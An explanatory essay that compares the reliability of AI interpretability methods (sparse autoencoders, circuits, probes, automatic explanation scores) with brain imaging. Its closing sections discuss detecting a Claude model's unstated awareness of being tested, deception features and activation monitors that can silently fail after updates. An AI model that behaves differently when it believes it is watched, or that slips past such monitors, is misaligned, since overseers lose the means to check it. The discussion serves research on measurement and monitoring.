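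Suppose one SAE describes a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another describes it equally well with (.71, .71) and (−.71, .71). The average of their first directions is (.85, .35), which is just a third choice of direction. Averaging over a hundred SAEs would not get any closer to a correct one, because no direction in the plane is more correct than another.

### People and prompts

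Small samples of people and small sets of prompts cause similar errors. An edge that scores just above the cutoff for a circuit will probably score lower on new prompts, just as a barely significant correlation tends to shrink in a new sample of people.

Adding prompts is far easier than adding people, since a short program can write a thousand more sentences about Mary and John. But brain imagers can define the population they want to sample, such as American children aged nine and ten, while interpretability researchers have no agreed population of prompts for a behaviour. A researcher who uses 10,000 prompts from one template may get a precise answer that applies only to that template, and one who combines templates can mix several mechanisms into one circuit.

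Researchers can't learn about other models by running more prompts through the same one. A researcher who runs 10,000 prompts through GPT-2 has still studied only one model, just as Michon and colleagues studied only two women, though they scanned each for 12 hours.

### An ICC for features

The ICC can be used in interpretability if researchers score each feature more than once. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* with automatic interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model's explanation of a feature predicts where it activates. Features take the place of people, so a high ICC means that the same features are rated easy to explain each time.

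The study covered about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and used four kinds of score. In simulation, a second model uses the explanation to predict how strongly the feature activates on each token. In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Purity measures whether high activations occur only on texts that fit the explanation. The table gives the ICCs, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

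| What changes between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | .03, .16 | .15, .41 | .08, .02 | .12, .11 |
| Random draw of example texts | −.02, −.05 | .18, .07 | .35, .16 | −.01, −.08 |
| Model that writes the explanation | .57, .44 | .75, .85 | .30, .13 | .48, .29 |
| Wording of the explanation | .86, .93 | .82, .93 | .24, .27 | .65, .85 |

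Drawing a new random sample from the same collection of texts reordered the features almost completely. For three of the four scores, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, which with 250 features is an average of less than one feature in common.

Rewording the explanation changed most scores very little, but the example texts in this row stayed the same. The row's high ICCs are therefore like the agreement between two halves of one brain scan, when the person's head position and mood are the same.

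Some of the variation between text collections may be real, since a feature for computer code will look different on Wikipedia. That explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. Even between these two, the ten best features for simulation overlapped less than expected by chance.

The average scores were much steadier. Across four collections of text, Pythia's mean detection score stayed between .655 and .688. This is the closest parallel to fMRI in the interpretability literature, because here too the average is stable while individual scores are not. Averaging repeated measurements may also be the remedy for noisy scores in both fields. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising Pythia's detection ICC from .18 to .75 would require averaging about 14 random draws. The formula can't be used for simulation scores, because their estimated ICC is below zero.

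van der Ben and colleagues also found that these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. They conclude that researchers can't reliably attribute a difference in scores to the type of SAE if they used one collection of texts and one draw.

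That conclusion is too strong for averages. The largest difference between two types of SAE on Pythia was .44 standard deviations, which is three to five standard errors with 100 to 250 features in each group. Noise in single features mostly cancels out in such a comparison, as it does in a group map. But the difference almost vanished on another score, and comparisons between papers that used different texts remain doubtful. The study used a single scoring model and one layer of each language model. Its authors recommend that papers report the texts, the number of draws, the explaining model and at least one measure of stability.

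### Why .397 and 30% are not comparable

Elliott and colleagues found an average ICC of .397, and Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. These numbers measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether SAEs are less reliable than brain scans.

An ICC is the share of variance in scores that comes from differences between people, so it falls if the people are more alike. Computing it requires a score at each session for people who can be identified at both. Features have no such identity from one SAE to the next until a matching rule pairs them. The match rate, which is the share of features that are matched, depends on that rule, the similarity threshold and the dictionary size. Raising the threshold from .7 to .9 would lower the match rate even if the SAEs stayed the same, whereas an ICC has no such threshold.

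The match rate and the ICC can differ widely. In the study of interpretability scores, the researchers scored the same SAE's features every time, so the match rate was 100% by definition, yet several of the ICCs were about zero. Conversely, two SAEs might share only 30% of their features, but those shared features might activate at almost exactly the same rates in both, which would give an ICC near 1 for activation rate.

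### What researchers can do with a frozen network

Running the same text through a frozen network gives the same activations each time, apart from tiny rounding differences, whereas a person never responds to the same picture in exactly the same way twice. Interpretability researchers can therefore vary one thing at a time and know that nothing else has changed.

Models that write out long chains of reasoning are a partial exception, because they choose each token at random from a set of likely ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a way to measure how much one sentence in such a chain matters. Researchers restart the model 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare how often it reaches the right answer. If the model is right about half the time, chance alone can shift the difference by up to 14 percentage points in either direction.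 Even with frozen weights, the model's answers then vary from trial to trial, a little like a volunteer's responses, although repeating the trial 10,000 times would not produce fatigue or practice effects.

Researchers also know every weight in the network and can easily switch off any component. Brain imagers can't measure the strength of each connection in a living brain, and they mostly rely on injuries or brain stimulation to learn what happens when a region stops working. But complete access does not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues could check every circuit in a tiny network, and they found 85 that worked perfectly.

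Disagreement between seeds is therefore different from measurement noise. If two scans give a person different scores, at least one score must be wrong about the person's lasting level, but two SAEs can learn different features and both adequately describe the same activations.

Researchers might avoid the SAE. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern language models are understandable without one. Preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of its neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. The exact figure depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes.

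If this is right, variation from SAE seeds would disappear, because a frozen model's neurons are fixed. Differences between retrained models would remain, since Gurnee and colleagues found that few neurons had consistent counterparts in retrained copies of GPT-2.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and his colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity was significantly related to the photographs. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for multiple tests, and with so many voxels, some will pass by chance. Bennett later reviewed the repeatability of fMRI with Michael Miller.

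*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, released in December 2025 and later revised, argues that the same weakness is more serious in interpretability. The researchers gave BERT, an early Google language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged each layer's activations over each sentence, then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p < .05, even though the model had never been trained.

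A correction for multiple tests should remove those correlations, as it did for the salmon. The paper also reports a result that is harder to dismiss, in which a simple probe trained on the random model's activations predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. A random network still gives different words different activations, so the probe can probably learn which words go with good reviews. The activations therefore contain information about sentiment, even though the network has not learned to compute it.

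The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. The examples from brain imaging show that only some of them come from noise.

| Failure | Example in interpretability | Similar case in brain imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result varies with the sample, seed or settings, or is a chance finding among many tests | A circuit that changes with the sample of prompts | A correlation from 25 people |
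| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | A linear probe for a concept that forms a curve | A standard blood-flow curve for a region that responds differently |
| Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Several circuits that all compute XOR | Activity in one region that several mental states could have caused |
| Mismatch: the measurement is not what the claim is about | A probe can read a concept, so the researcher concludes that the network computes it | A stronger BOLD signal taken as proof that neurons used more oxygen |

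The paper recommends comparing every finding with a null baseline to catch some of these failures. Researchers can repeat the analysis on the same network with random weights and check whether the trained network scores clearly higher. They can also randomise a single block, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained checkpoint, each of which rules out a different alternative explanation. In the paper's tests on probes, the comparison eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the remaining effects.

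Such baselines need not take much compute. If a trained network scores higher than all of B random ones, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough for p < .05. Brain imaging researchers can shuffle the labels on their data, but they can't build a living brain with the same anatomy and random connections.

### Features in random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applies this kind of baseline to SAEs. Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared each trained model with three random versions of it. The first was the model before training. The second replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output.

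They also needed a case where there was nothing to find, so they used the trained model but fed it a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated.

A language model explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise input were near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models. An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues also found that such scores could separate trained from random networks, but its models had only one layer.

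An average over 100 features can be stable when the individual scores are not, so this result can hold even though fuzzing was the least reliable score in van der Ben and colleagues' study. The low scores for the noise input also show that fuzzing can identify features that follow no pattern in the text. The results are better explained by fuzzing detecting patterns in the text, whether or not training put them into the model.

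Heap and colleagues could tell the trained and random models apart by checking whether each feature's strongest activations fell on one token or were spread over many. Features in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while those in the random models stayed simple throughout. A random network may just pass on the structure of its input, in which most words are rare, and an SAE can then find a feature for each word. The similar scores therefore don't mean that trained and random models contain the same features.

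### When several explanations fit

A random baseline can't detect non-identifiability, because two incompatible explanations may both do far better on the trained network than on a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this the deeper problem and gives it a formal definition. An explanation e is a simplified model that has to answer questions about the network, such as what it would output if a certain neuron were off. Its risk is its average error:

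risk(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

D measures how far apart two answers are. The problem is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest risk, not counting harmless differences such as the order of the features. If several tie for the lowest risk, the paper says researchers should report all of them instead of whichever one their method happened to find.

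Suppose a network computes the XOR of two inputs, A and B. In one explanation, neuron N means "A and B", and the network uses it to rule out the case where both inputs are 1. In another, N means "A without B", one of the two cases in which the output should be 1. Both explanations predict the right output for all four input combinations, so checking the network's outputs can't distinguish them. But if a researcher forces N to 1 when both inputs are 0, the first explanation predicts an output of 0 and the second predicts 1.

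Interventions that are easy to run can therefore settle some, but not all, of the disagreements that observation can't. Méloux and colleagues found matches for two different XOR algorithms that passed every intervention test. For SAEs and probes, the paper's main remedy is to narrow the set of allowed explanations, for example by preferring simpler ones. This is justified only if there is reason to think the network's real features are simple in that way. Otherwise, the explanations agree only because researchers chose the same restriction.

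### Does an explanation have to be unique?

A decomposition might be useful even if another would have served equally well. In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced a change of direction along these lines. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for judging methods by how well they do on measurable tasks connected to safety, instead of aiming for complete understanding. In its account of its plans, the team accepts that interpretability is "weak at being complete or precise", so it has chosen goals that don't require high confidence in an explanation.

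Several results support this view. The steering vectors in *CircuitSteer* barely changed even when the circuits behind them changed, and Cho and colleagues' less stable SAEs were often better for classifying text than their more stable ones. A researcher who only wants to steer or classify can test directly whether the method works, and has little reason to care whether every feature would reappear with a new seed.

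Tests of usefulness also need a baseline, however. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that a benchmark of useful tasks can itself produce spurious findings if it has no null and no measure of uncertainty. If a probe on a random network classified reviews as well as a probe on the trained network, its accuracy would not be evidence of what the trained network had learned. Complex methods also need to be compared with simple ones. Nanda cites work by Anthropic in which plain activation steering was more effective than complex methods at dealing with a Claude model's awareness of being tested.

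The two sides agree on more than it seems. The dead-salmon paper also treats explanations as tools, and it exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. They disagree when a researcher moves from "this direction helps us predict the model" to "this is a feature the model uses". The second claim requires evidence against the alternatives, which a useful result doesn't provide.

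### How much stability each use needs

A one-off discovery needs very little stability in the method that produced it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a tool in which one language model turns an activation into text and another rebuilds the activation from that text. Anthropic used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research round-up, the tool helped trace unprompted replies in Russian to badly formatted training data. Once someone has found the faulty data, it doesn't matter whether a second autoencoder would have led to it.

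The same audit looked for signs that Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The tool reported such beliefs in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% on ordinary conversations, which served as the null baseline. A rate just above 5% would be weak evidence on its own, but the rate also changed as predicted when the researchers made the tests more realistic or steered the model's awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, which is a better safeguard here than repeating the analysis with a new seed.

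A claim to have listed all of a model's features needs far more evidence. Researchers would have to show that new seeds and larger dictionaries have stopped adding features that carry new information, which hasn't happened so far. Claims that something is absent must meet the same standard. If one SAE has no feature for deception, that doesn't show the model is honest, because another SAE might have one. Google DeepMind therefore wants to gather evidence about particular incidents instead of trying to prove that a model is safe in general.

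A monitor has to keep working as the model changes. Probes are attractive for this because they reuse activations the model has already computed, so they need little extra compute and can run all the time. A monitor's usefulness depends on how often it catches bad behaviour and how often it raises false alarms, and both rates could stay the same even if the underlying features changed.

An update can break a monitor that was perfectly repeatable on the old model. Between two distant checkpoints of Pythia-70M, directions rotated by about 44 degrees. If a probe's direction rotated that much, an activation that used to score 1 would score only .72, too low to trigger an alarm set at .8. Developers would need to test the probe on labelled examples after every update and refit it if necessary, because agreement between seeds on the old model would not reveal the problem.

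Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards these narrower uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating unwanted behaviour and monitoring activations. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may catch less. Lindsey argues this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.
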